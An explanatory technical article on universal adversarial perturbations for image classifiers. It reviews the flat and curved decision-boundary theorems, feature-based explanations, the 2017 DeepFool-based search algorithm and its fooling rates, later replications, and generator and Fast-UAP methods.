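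Under the L-infinity norm, random noise must be about c√d times as large as the minimal perturbation to cross the decision boundary, where c is defined as in the comparison of the two norms. On ImageNet, this factor is about 310 for a classifier with normally distributed weights, but only 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel value.

### Boundaries near different images face similar ways

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions by computing r(x) for many validation images on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Each r(x) is perpendicular (normal) to the decision boundary. They scaled these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values fell quickly, whereas they would decline slowly if the normals were unrelated. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions.

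The experimenters then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to a fresh set of images. This vector changed the labels of nearly 38 percent of the images, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space. According to the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker confined to a *random* 100-dimensional subspace would need a norm of about 2,000 even with a different vector for each image.

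A rough calculation gives a figure close to 38 percent. In 100 dimensions, a random vector of norm 2,000 has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along a boundary's normal, and it reaches the boundary if that component is at least 52 in the right direction. If the components are normally distributed, this happens about 40 percent of the time. The match is partly luck, because the normals don't lie entirely in the subspace and an image usually has several boundaries nearby. The calculation also can't give more than 50 percent, however long the vector is, because a random vector points away from the boundary half the time. The original algorithm reached 85 percent at the same norm, partly because it chooses a good direction instead of a random one.

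### The flat-boundary theorem

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves two theorems about when small universal perturbations must exist. Both assume, for simplicity, that r(x) has length 1 for every image, so sizes are multiples of the distance to the boundary. In these units, the ImageNet bound of 2,000 is about 39, and random noise needs a size of about 388.

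The flat theorem is about universal directions. A universal direction v fools the classifier on an image x if either x + v or x − v gets a new label. A universal vector, which is what the rest of the literature calls a universal perturbation, fools it only if x + v gets a new label. If a direction works on a share 1 − δ of images, the better of its two signs is only guaranteed to work on half that share, as in the balanced two-class linear case.

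The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some subspace of m dimensions contains almost all of each normal. More precisely, the projection of r(x) onto it has length at least 1 − ξ′. (ξ′ is an alignment error. The paper writes it as ξ, but it is unrelated to the size bound.)
- Within a radius ρ of each image, the boundary is flat enough that x + v or x − v changes its label whenever |r(x)·v| ≥ 1.

There is then a universal direction that works on at least a share 1 − δ of images and has an L2 norm of at most

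ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ′)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The proof picks v at random from the sphere of radius ρ in the subspace. The expected share of images on which v works equals the probability that v works on a given image, averaged over the images. For a given image, v works if its component along the normal is large enough. A random unit vector in m dimensions has a component of at least δ/√(em) along a fixed direction with probability at least 1 − δ, and multiplying by ρ scales that component up to the required distance. The expected share is therefore at least 1 − δ, so at least one v works on at least that share of the images.

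This bound can be very loose. With one dimension and no alignment error, a vector of norm 1 works on every image. But the formula gives 8.2 for δ = 0.2 and 33 for δ = 0.05, because the proof uses the same estimate for random vectors in every case.

The flat model also fails to account for the ImageNet results. The normals of a linear classifier with L classes are differences between weight vectors, so they span at most L − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 classes and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 261, or a norm of 13,400 on the pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound even larger. Since a norm of 2,000 is enough in practice, they conclude that a flat model explains the vulnerability only in part.

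### The curved-boundary theorem

A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends around the image, as the surface of a ball bends around a point inside it. Moving at right angles to r(x) reaches such a boundary, though it would never reach a flat one. This holds for both v and −v, which is why the second theorem covers universal vectors.

Here m is the dimension of a subspace of directions along which the boundaries near most images are positively curved. The number κ is a lower bound on that curvature. For an image x and a direction v in the subspace, take the flat slice through x that contains r(x) and v. Within this slice and near x, the region with x's label has to fit inside a disk whose radius is inversely proportional to κ. For almost every image, this must hold for all but a share β of the directions in the subspace. There is then a universal vector with an L2 norm of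 at most

ρ = √(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β. The logarithm is natural.

The proof again draws a vector at random, now ρv with v of length 1. If the disk stands in for the real boundary, the label changes when

κρ² + κ − 1 + ρ(1 − 2κ)(v·r) ≥ 0.

The term κρ² comes from the curvature and helps whatever the direction of v. When v is perpendicular to r, a norm of 1/√κ is enough, which gives the second term of the bound. The last term on the left hurts when v points away from the boundary. In m dimensions, though, |v·r| is rarely much larger than 1/√m, so a limited increase in the norm, given by the first term of the bound, keeps the probability of failure below δ.

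(Two slips in the paper could confuse a reader who checks the derivation. The definition of the curved model has its inequality the wrong way round, although the proof uses the correct one. The paper also gives the disk a radius of 1/κ, while the formula implies 1/(2κ). Neither changes the form of the result.)

The flat bound grows with √m because normals spread over more dimensions are harder to align with. The first term of the curved bound instead shrinks with √m, because a random v is closer to perpendicular to r(x) when there are more curved dimensions. However, a larger subspace has to include directions with less curvature, which lowers κ.

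The bounds also differ in how much extra size a higher target costs:

| Target rate, with β = 0 | δ | Flat bound, relative to 80% | First term of curved bound, relative to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 4 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 20 | 1.52 |

Raising the target fooling rate from 80 to 95 percent quadruples the flat bound, but it increases the first term of the curved bound by about 27 percent and leaves the second term unchanged. For m = 100 and κ = 0.0078, which corresponds to a disk with a radius of about 64 times the image's distance from the boundary, the curved bound is 39 at 80 percent and 46 at 95 percent, or about 2,000 and 2,400 on ImageNet. A fairly gentle bend in the boundary, if enough images share it, would therefore explain the sizes that experimenters found.

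These figures assume that β is zero. If β is 0.1, the theorem cannot guarantee a fooling rate above 90 percent, whatever the value of δ. If β is 0.04, guaranteeing 95 percent requires δ = 0.01 instead of 0.05.

### Random vectors from the curved subspace

The proof suggests a simple attack, which is to find the curved subspace and draw a random vector from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet (a small early network) trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest the image, using the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). They averaged these matrices and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. On 1,000 unseen images, the average curvature along random directions in this subspace was clearly positive, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

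Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled the random vectors to one fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The vectors fooled it on nearly 85 percent of validation images. The original algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often at the same norm, and the researchers took this as confirmation that curvature governs robustness to universal perturbations.

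The test does not fully support that conclusion. The LeNet comparison only compares random draws with each other, and random draws do much worse when boundaries are flat because half of them point the wrong way. Khrulkov and Oseledets also reached a 60 percent fooling rate on VGG-19 using only first derivatives. The test is good evidence that shared curvature is sufficient for a strong attack that takes little compute, but weaker evidence that it is necessary.

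The theorem requires a minimum curvature in every direction of the slice for almost every image, but the experiment measured only average curvature, and only along the boundary. The 85 percent figure is therefore consistent with the theorem but was not calculated from it.

Other observations also fit the explanation based on curved decision boundaries. In CaffeNet and LeNet, slices of the boundary along perturbations from the original algorithm showed strong positive curvature, although that algorithm has no geometric constraint. Slices along random directions were nearly flat, consistent with the random-noise law. Different perturbations drawn from the curved subspace were almost perpendicular to each other, which would explain why one network has many different universal perturbations. The subspaces of LeNet and Network-in-Network, another CIFAR-10 model, had nearly the same leading directions.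 The boundary of VGG-16 also had mostly positive curvature along a direction computed on CaffeNet, which may be why universal perturbations transfer.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems show that a perturbation of a certain size exists under certain conditions. This puts an upper bound on the smallest size needed, but it cannot rule out smaller perturbations or show that a network without shared curvature is safe. Setting every ‖r(x)‖ to 1 also removes the variation in distance between images and boundaries, and that variation helps determine the shape of a measured size–fooling curve.

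The results apply only to the L2 norm, which does not keep changes to individual pixels small. If a perturbation of an ImageNet image had an L2 norm of 2,000 and normally distributed entries, its largest entry would be around 25, well above the usual L-infinity bound of 10. Clipping the entries to between -10 and 10 would produce a different vector, to which the theorem does not apply.

The evidence for the assumptions comes from networks designed in 2014 or earlier, and the test of random vectors from the curved subspace used only LeNet. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, also note that the decision boundaries of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so their curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Experimenters estimate curvature from differences between nearby gradients, which amounts to smoothing the boundary first. The theorem can still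 apply to these networks, because it only needs the region to fit inside a disk over a distance ρ, and a region with flat sides can do that.

### Features instead of curvature

In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues described research into why universal perturbations exist as "still in its infancy". The usual explanations of single-image attacks, such as local linearity and the large number of input values, do not easily explain why one vector works on many images.

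Jetley and colleagues accept that the curved directions exist but interpret them as the features the network uses to recognise classes. They computed the directions separately for each class and recorded the class scores while moving images along each direction. Positively curved directions pushed images into the class, negatively curved ones pushed them out, and flat ones had almost no effect. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes to a picture of a deer changed its label to "frog". The class score followed a similar curve for most images, shifted up or down by the rest of the image. If a pattern's effect adds to the effect of the rest of the image, the pattern will work on almost any image.

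To test whether networks rely on these directions, Jetley and colleagues removed everything else from the images. In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions were far less useful. Universal perturbations and two kinds of single-image perturbation were concentrated in the same useful directions.

This account explains two facts that the theorems don't. The first is that universal perturbations tend to push most images into a few dominant labels, even when the attacker hasn't chosen a target, as directions tied to particular classes would. The second is that subtracting a pattern often has a similar effect to adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

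Curvature also looks less fundamental because Jetley and colleagues found that singular vectors of ordinary DeepFool perturbations, which are computed from first derivatives, reproduced the same pattern of classification accuracy. High curvature may then be a sign that the network is sensitive to a direction, and that sensitivity may be what causes the errors. They compared accuracies rather than universal fooling rates, so the result does not directly contradict the LeNet experiment.

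The theory predicts that suppressing these directions necessarily reduces accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank AlexNet's input images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and then enlarged them again. Accuracy fell from 57.75 to 48.1 percent, and the fooling rate of perturbations computed separately for each image fell from 100 to 41.65 percent. Making those perturbations ten times larger raised the fooling rate to 88.3 percent, so much of the apparent protection was an increase in the perturbation size needed to fool the network.

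In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues analyzed class scores instead of decision boundaries. They compared a network's full list of scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together. To validate the method, they took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs and added the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96 percent of those cases, that photograph's scores correlated better with the sum's scores than the other photograph's did.

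For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the combined scores followed the perturbation and were almost unrelated to the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains the features and the image acts as noise. An untargeted perturbation dominated less, and perturbations made for a single image behaved like noise themselves. The idea led to a working method in which an attacker computes a targeted perturbation using unrelated photographs as the background noise. Unlike the curved theorem, however, the idea provides no formula for how large the perturbation has to be.

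Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested how much useful information universal perturbations carry. They used ten broad ImageNet classes and an L2 size bound of 6.0 on the 0–1 scale, or 1,530 on the 0–255 scale. They gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and relabelled the image to match, so that only the perturbations carried information about the new labels. A network trained on these images correctly classified 74.5 percent of normal test images if the perturbations were made for single images and 23.2 percent if they were universal, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

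Universal perturbations therefore contain some of the features that networks use to classify, but much less useful signal than single-image perturbations do. They also transferred less well to other networks. Both findings count against a strong version of the feature account, in which universal perturbations are simply the network's main class features. The score may be low because a network can learn to spot a repeated pattern without learning anything that helps on clean images. Consistent with this, the score fell as more images shared each perturbation, from 74.5 percent for one image to 34.3 percent for 16 and 19.1 percent for 256.

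The universal patterns looked more meaningful to people than single-image perturbations did. When magnified, they showed recognisable pieces of birds, cats and cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective. The universal patterns kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across the picture, whereas the effect of single-image perturbations dropped to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

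### Training as a cause

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that ordinary training can produce a universal direction even when a robust network exists. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres have norm √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the clusters are far apart. There is a two-layer ReLU network that classifies almost all new points correctly, and almost no perturbation smaller than √d/8 can fool it.

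Training produces a different network. Frei and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow converges towards networks that classify new points well but share a weakness to a perturbation z. This vector is a suitably scaled sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. Subtracting z from points with a positive label and adding it to the others changes the predicted label of almost all of them. The norm of z is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is a lower bound on each label's share of the clusters. With many clusters and a fixed c, this is much smaller than √d.

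The robust network has one unit for each cluster, so near any point its score responds to only one cluster's direction. The trained networks respond to all k directions, much as a linear classifier does, and small steps along each direction add up. Since z depends only on the data, the same direction works against every network that training could reach. This is a theoretical case of transfer. The proof does not use boundary curvature. Like the flat theorem, it gives a universal direction rather than a universal vector, because the sign of z depends on the label.

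The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. With d = 150,528, perpendicular centres and clusters about as wide as their distance from the origin, the condition on k allows fewer than one cluster. If the clusters are very tight, with a radius of about 1 instead of √d, it allows about 309. The theorem therefore shows that training can cause the problem, but its formula is unsuitable for estimating perturbation sizes for ImageNet.

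An earlier result, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), covered only the training points of two-layer networks. Frei and colleagues extended it to new points, but neither proof covers deeper networks. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) showed that the implicit bias depends on the architecture. For similar clustered data, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version can make the same kind of training lead to robust networks.

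## The 2017 experiment: fixed size bounds and the fooling rates they gave

Most of this theory is meant to explain the results of one experiment, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017, along with the algorithm that produced the perturbations. The algorithm takes both the size bound ξ and the tolerance δ as inputs but uses them very differently, so its fooling rates are limited evidence about the trade-off between the two.

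### The search, step by step

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set X of sample images. It goes through the images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to image xᵢ. If the label already differs from the clean image's label, skip to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push Δvᵢ, measured in the L2 norm, that changes the label of xᵢ + v.
3. Add the push to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size bound, project it back.
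5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on all of X. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and otherwise start another pass.

DeepFool finds the push. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current point. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. For each rival class, let g be the amount by which its score trails the score of the original class, and let w be the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the original's. If the scores really were linear, the boundary with that rival would be at a distance of g/‖w‖₂. DeepFool picks the rival with the nearest boundary and takes the step

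r = (g / ‖w‖₂²) · w

It then recalculates the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total push by 2 percent, because the steps tend to end on the boundary instead of beyond it. The method is greedy, so the push is short but not always the shortest possible.

DeepFool is also the slowest step. On GoogLeNet, it took about 0.8 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time, so a first pass over 10,000 images could take up to about two hours.

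Each update to the perturbation is computed from only one image, so the update or the projection that follows may move an earlier image back into the region of its original label. The fooling rate can therefore fall as well as rise during a pass, and *Universal Adversarial Training* notes that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

### The two projections

Both projections return the nearest vector within the bound, measured by L2 distance. The vector v = (6, −3, 2) has an L2 norm of √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 and an L-infinity norm of 6.

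- With an L2 bound of 3.5, the projection multiplies every entry by 3.5/7 and gives (3, −1.5, 1).
- With an L-infinity bound of 3, it cuts the 6 to 3, leaves the other entries alone, and gives (3, −3, 2).

The L2 projection shortens v without changing its direction. In this example, the L-infinity projection reduces only the largest entry, which turns v by about 19 degrees.

The L2 projection also gradually reduces the influence of earlier images on v, so the order of the images matters. Once v has a norm of 2,000, adding a push of norm 100 at right angles to it and projecting back shrinks everything already in v by about 0.1 percent. After 800 such pushes, the earlier contributions have only a little over a third of their original weight.

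Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the image set X five ways and got five different patterns for GoogLeNet. After they scaled the patterns to length 1, no two had an inner product above 0.1, so the angle between any two was at least 84 degrees. They later retrained a network on a pool of such patterns.

### What ξ and δ control

ξ limits the size of the perturbation at every step, while δ only determines when to stop. Two runs with the same ξ and the same images in the same order therefore produce the same sequence of perturbations, except that the run with the smaller δ may continue for more passes.

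A lower target fooling rate therefore usually won't produce a smaller perturbation. The minimal perturbation of a typical ImageNet picture has an L2 norm of about 52, and the average for CaffeNet in the *DeepFool* experiments, 0.27 percent of the picture's norm, works out at about 135. If every push were between these two lengths and at right angles to v, v would reach a norm of 2,000 after about 220 to 1,500 pushes, well within the first pass over 10,000 images. The algorithm checks its target only at the end of a pass, so unless the pushes largely cancel out, v is at the bound by then whether the target is 50 percent or 80. This fits the stated aim of finding a perturbation that is small enough rather than the smallest one.

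Some combinations of ξ and δ are impossible to satisfy, and the original loop then never ends. Suppose a classifier gives one label to positive numbers and another to negative ones, and X contains only the inputs +1 and −1. The first push takes v to about −1, which fools the input +1. The input −1 has moved to about −2, so the second push takes v to about +1. This fools the input −1 but returns the input +1 to its original label. Every pass ends with at most one input fooled, so the loop will never reach a target above 50 percent, however large ξ is.

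The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox guards against this by capping the number of iterations. Its current defaults are 20 passes, a δ of 0.2 and an L-infinity bound of 10. It also records the fooling rate and whether the search converged. Users should check both, because in the pseudocode of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* a run that hits the cap returns its last v, which may not be the best one it found.

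The default bound of 10 assumes pixel values between 0 and 255. On the 0–1 scale it is effectively no bound.

The algorithm was still in use in 2025, when *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* applied it, with DeepFool and a loop limit, to networks that recognise radio transmitters by their signals.

### Fooling rates on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They chose the bounds of 2,000 and 10 so that the patterns would be almost invisible. The fooling rates on the validation images were:

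| Network | L2 bound of 2,000 | L-infinity bound of 10 | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | L-infinity, by 7.7 points |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | L-infinity, by 6.7 points |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | L2, by 12.0 points |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | L2, by 6.7 points |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | L2, by 3.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | L2, by 4.5 points |

The fooling rates on X were all within 2.4 percentage points of these figures. Patterns computed from 10,000 images therefore worked about as well on new photographs as on those 10,000.

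The paper gives neither the δ nor the number of passes used for the table. A δ of 0.2 would require a pattern to fool 80 percent of X, but the L-infinity patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled only 78.5 and 77.8 percent. Those runs must have stopped because the target was lower or for some other reason, such as a cap on passes. If the target was lower, more passes might have raised the fooling rate, so the figures could be some way below the best rates possible at these sizes.

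### Comparing the two norms

The table does not compare the two norms at equal size, because the L-infinity bound allows nearly twice the L2 norm that the L2 bound does. The L2 perturbations had the higher fooling rate on four of the six networks. The L-infinity perturbations had the higher rate on CaffeNet and VGG-F, and their larger L2 norm could be the whole reason.

On the other four networks, the L2 pattern had a higher fooling rate even though its L2 norm was probably smaller. This agrees with the geometric result that the best L2 pattern is at least as strong as the L-infinity pattern when their sizes match. The paper doesn't report the L2 norms of the actual L-infinity patterns, so we can't tell how unequal the budgets were.

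The search also favors L2, because DeepFool minimises the L2 norm of each push even when v has an L-infinity bound. This matters for the linear classifier with weights (3, 1, 1, 1). Suppose an image's score must shift by 6 to change its label, and no entry of v may exceed 1.1.

- DeepFool's L2 push is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Clipping reduces it to (1.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which shifts the score by only 4.8, so the label stays the same.
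- The smallest push in the L-infinity norm is (1, 1, 1, 1). It fits within the bound and shifts the score by the full 6.

If the algorithm returns to this image on later passes, it raises the three smaller entries, but each pass closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap. The mismatch slows the L-infinity search and may keep it from finding the most effective perturbation the bound allows.

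The *DeepFool* paper includes an L-infinity version of the attack, with the step (g / ‖w‖₁) · sign(w), but the universal algorithm doesn't use it. The Toolbox lets users replace DeepFool with other attacks, including some designed for L-infinity bounds, so the attack and the bound can use the same norm.

CaffeNet and VGG-F, with eight layers each, are the shallowest of the six networks. Depth might be related to their higher L-infinity fooling rates, but two networks are too few to tell.

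### A full-scale replication

In *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Kühne and Tödtli repeated the L-infinity experiment on five of the six networks, again with 10,000 training images, 50,000 validation images and a bound of 10. Their fooling rates were lower on four networks and slightly higher on GoogLeNet, which they call Inception.

| Network | 2017 experiment | 2020 replication |
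|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% |

These gaps are too large to be sampling error, since the test used 50,000 images. Stopping too early does not explain them either, because Kühne and Tödtli ran 20 passes, and by then the fooling rate typically varied by less than half a percentage point. With no cap on the number of passes, a run with a target fooling rate of 80 percent would probably never have ended on three of these networks.

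Several of Kühne and Tödtli's settings may have differed from those in the original experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not specify which trained weights they used, so Kühne and Tödtli used publicly available ones. DeepFool also requires setting the number of rival classes to consider for each image. Checking all 1,000 was too slow, and checking more classes generally, though not always, gave higher fooling rates.

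The projection is another possible cause. Kühne and Tödtli's pseudocode rescales the whole vector under either norm instead of clipping individual entries under L-infinity. With an L-infinity bound of 3, rescaling turns (6, −3, 2) into (3, −1.5, 1) instead of (3, −3, 2), so one large entry shrinks all the others. If their program also rescaled, it used much less of the permitted energy. The higher rate on GoogLeNet counts somewhat against this explanation, and the pseudocode may describe the program only loosely.

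Whatever the cause, the gaps of 19 and 24 percentage points on the two VGG networks are larger than any difference between the two norms' fooling rates in the 2017 table. Changes in weights and settings can evidently affect the fooling rate more than the choice between these two bounds.

Transfer was even harder to reproduce. In the 2017 experiment, the L-infinity pattern for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53 percent of images, and every pattern fooled every network on at least 39 percent. In the replication, the GoogLeNet pattern fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 each on only 16 percent of images, compared with 39 to 46 percent in the original. Kühne and Tödtli still found some transfer between every pair of networks, and their patterns had the same fine green and magenta lines as the originals.

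### The size–fooling curve for CaffeNet

The 2017 table gives one size for each norm. For other sizes, there is only the curve that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew by rescaling one CaffeNet perturbation, computed with an L2 bound of 2,000, to norms of up to 10,000. They also rescaled five other vectors:

- a random vector
- the DeepFool perturbation of one randomly chosen image
- the fast gradient sign perturbation of one image
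- the sum of the separate adversarial perturbations of the images in X
- the average ImageNet picture

The universal perturbation's fooling rate rises steeply at small norms. At a norm of 2,000 it reaches about 85 percent, compared with 10 percent for the random vector. A conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compares the six vectors at equal norm, reporting 85 percent for the universal perturbation and between 2 and 45 percent for the other five.

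The sum of separate perturbations is the most informative comparison. Like v, it adds up perturbations for the individual images in X, but each one is computed from a clean image, regardless of which images the sum already fools. The sum fooled at most 45 percent of images, so adjusting each perturbation to the current v must raise the fooling rate by at least 40 percentage points at this size.

Rescaling tests only one direction, so the curve may understate the fooling rates possible at other sizes. With an L2 bound of 1,000, for example, a new search might exclude images far from a boundary and find a direction that works better on the rest. Unlike the true curve, the measured curve could also dip, because an image may leave its region as v gets longer and then re-enter it.

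The curve still gives an upper limit on the size an attacker needs. One vector of norm 2,000 fools about 85 percent of images on CaffeNet, so the smallest perturbation with that fooling rate has a norm of at most 2,000, though the experiment can't show how much smaller it could be.

The right-hand end of the curve has less practical meaning because a norm of 10,000 corresponds to an average change of about 26 per pixel value, five times the average at the original bound. The experiment includes no matching curve for the L-infinity norm or for the other five networks.

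### The number of training images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the size of X for GoogLeNet. With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the perturbation fooled more than 30 percent of the validation images. The rate rose as they added images, reaching the 79 to 82 percent shown in the table when they used 10,000 images. They attribute the perturbation's success on new images to the low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the boundary normals, since a few hundred images may be enough to find its main directions.

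The search stops once the fooling rate on X reaches the target. With 500 images, a pattern can reach the target partly by fitting those particular images, even if its fooling rate on new images is still low. So the experiment shows only how well this algorithm does with few images, and a different method may do much better. For example, the singular vectors of Khrulkov and Oseledets did far better than the original algorithm when both had only a small batch of images.

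### A small-scale replication from 2022

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Waris Radji (2022) repeated the L2 experiment with far fewer resources. Radji used VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, and VOC2012, a dataset with 20 classes and about 5,000 validation images. The network came pre-trained on ImageNet. Radji replaced and trained only its final layer, and the resulting network was 75 percent accurate.

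The L2 bound was again 2,000, and the target fooling rate was 80 percent. X contained 1,000 images, 50 from each class. The algorithm reached a fooling rate of only 56 percent on X. On the full validation set, the perturbation fooled the network on about 40 percent of images at a norm of 2,000, while a random vector needed a norm of 10,000 to reach the same rate.

The 40 percent figure slightly overstates the fooling rate on new images, because Radji took the 1,000 images in X from the validation set. If the perturbation fooled 560 of those and 2,000 of all 5,000, it fooled 1,440 of the 4,000 images outside X, or 36 percent. The 20-point gap between images in X and new images is far larger than the 2.4-point gap in the original experiment, which suggests that v was partly fitted to the images in X.

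Radji attributes the missed target to the small number of images. That is plausible, but a small X mainly lowers the fooling rate on *new* images. It does not obviously explain why the search stalled at 56 percent on X itself, since fewer images should be easier to fool with one perturbation. The number of classes may matter more. With 20 classes instead of 1,000, an image has far fewer decision boundaries nearby, so a perturbation has fewer ways to change its label.

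Radji also tested perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet. When scaled to the same norm, these perturbations fooled VGG-11 almost as often as the one computed for it. The three networks probably respond to many of the same patterns because they have similar designs and VGG-11 had kept its ImageNet weights in every layer except the last.

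## Later experiments at a fixed size, on images and other signals

A fooling rate measured at a fixed size is only a lower limit on the highest rate possible at that size. Several of the rates in the 2017 table were well below the maximum, since later searches achieved higher rates under the same bounds of 2,000 for the L2 norm and 10 for the L-infinity norm.

### Training a network to produce the pattern

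Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the image-by-image search with a generator, a second neural network whose output is the perturbation. Training repeats four steps:

1. Feed the generator a fixed picture of random noise, the same one every time.
2. Multiply its output u by min(1, ξ/‖u‖ₚ), which gives a vector v within the size bound.
3. Add v to training photographs and clip the sums to the valid range of pixel values.
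4. Run the classifier on the results and adjust the generator's weights so that the classifier makes larger errors.

The classifier itself never changes. After training, the attacker needs only v.

Step 2 rescales the whole vector even under L-infinity, which can leave many entries well below the size limit, as may have happened in Kühne and Tödtli's replication. But the generator here trains with this rescaling in place, so it can learn to produce entries of more even magnitude.

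| Network | Bound | 2017 algorithm | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | L2, 2,000 | 90.3% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19 | L2, 2,000 | 84.5% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-152 | L2, 2,000 | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | L-infinity, 10 | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | L-infinity, 10 | 77.8% | 80.1% |

On ResNet-152 the generator did worse than the older algorithm. If both groups attacked the same trained weights, a vector of that size with a fooling rate of 88.5 percent already existed, so the generator fell short of the maximum by at least nine percentage points. A newer method doesn't necessarily get closer to the maximum, and the best estimate of the maximum is the highest rate anyone has measured.

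Another result from Poursaeed and colleagues shows the same thing more clearly. They trained a generator to make a separate perturbation for each image. With an L-infinity bound of 10, these perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 80.8 percent of images, fewer than the 83.7 percent for the single universal perturbation. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image could use the universal one every time, so the highest possible fooling rate for separate perturbations cannot be lower than the rate for the universal one.

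The two norms produced very different patterns. The L2 pattern for VGG-16 had a bird-like shape in the top left corner, while the L-infinity pattern for VGG-19 spread across the whole picture and changed each pixel by the maximum allowed. The linear theory predicts this difference, since an L2 bound lets the attacker concentrate the change where the network is most sensitive. If a perturbation with the maximum L2 norm of 2,000 were confined to one sixteenth of the picture, each value there would typically change by about 21, twice the L-infinity bound. However, Poursaeed and colleagues used a different generator architecture for each norm, which may explain part of the difference.

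On the two VGG networks, the fooling rates of the L2 patterns were 10 and 15 percentage points higher than those of the L-infinity patterns, although the L-infinity bound allows nearly twice the L2 norm. In 2017, the L2 rates were also higher, by 12 and 7 points.

Training a pattern to fool two networks slightly lowers its fooling rate on each. A generator trained against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together reached fooling rates of 90.5 and 90.1 percent under the L2 bound, 3 to 5 points below the patterns made for each network alone. It also fooled ResNet-152, which was not used in training, on 54 percent of images, slightly more than either single-network pattern did.

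### Adding pushes that point the same way

For each image, the 2017 algorithm adds the shortest push across a decision boundary. *Fast-UAP* keeps the algorithm's loop but looks for the push across a boundary that makes the smallest possible angle with the current v, even if it is longer.

The reason is that pushes in different directions partly cancel. If v has an L2 norm of 5 and the push has a norm of 3, their sum has a norm of 8 when aligned, 5.8 when at right angles and 2 when opposed. Aligned pushes therefore bring v to the size bound sooner. On DenseNet-121, *Fast-UAP* reached a fooling rate of 60 percent in about 1,500 seconds, compared with 5,100 for the original algorithm.

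For the main comparison, both methods had an L-infinity bound of 10 and a target fooling rate of 100 percent, so they ran until the rate stopped rising. *Fast-UAP* was better on all seven ImageNet networks, by 6.6 percentage points on average. These are the three networks on which the original algorithm could not reach 80 percent:

| Network | Original algorithm | Fast-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.3% | 84.5% |
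| VGG-19 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.9% | 80.9% |

The original algorithm's fooling rates on the two VGG networks are within two percentage points of those reported in 2017, so the much lower rates in Kühne and Tödtli's replication probably came from the weights or settings they used.

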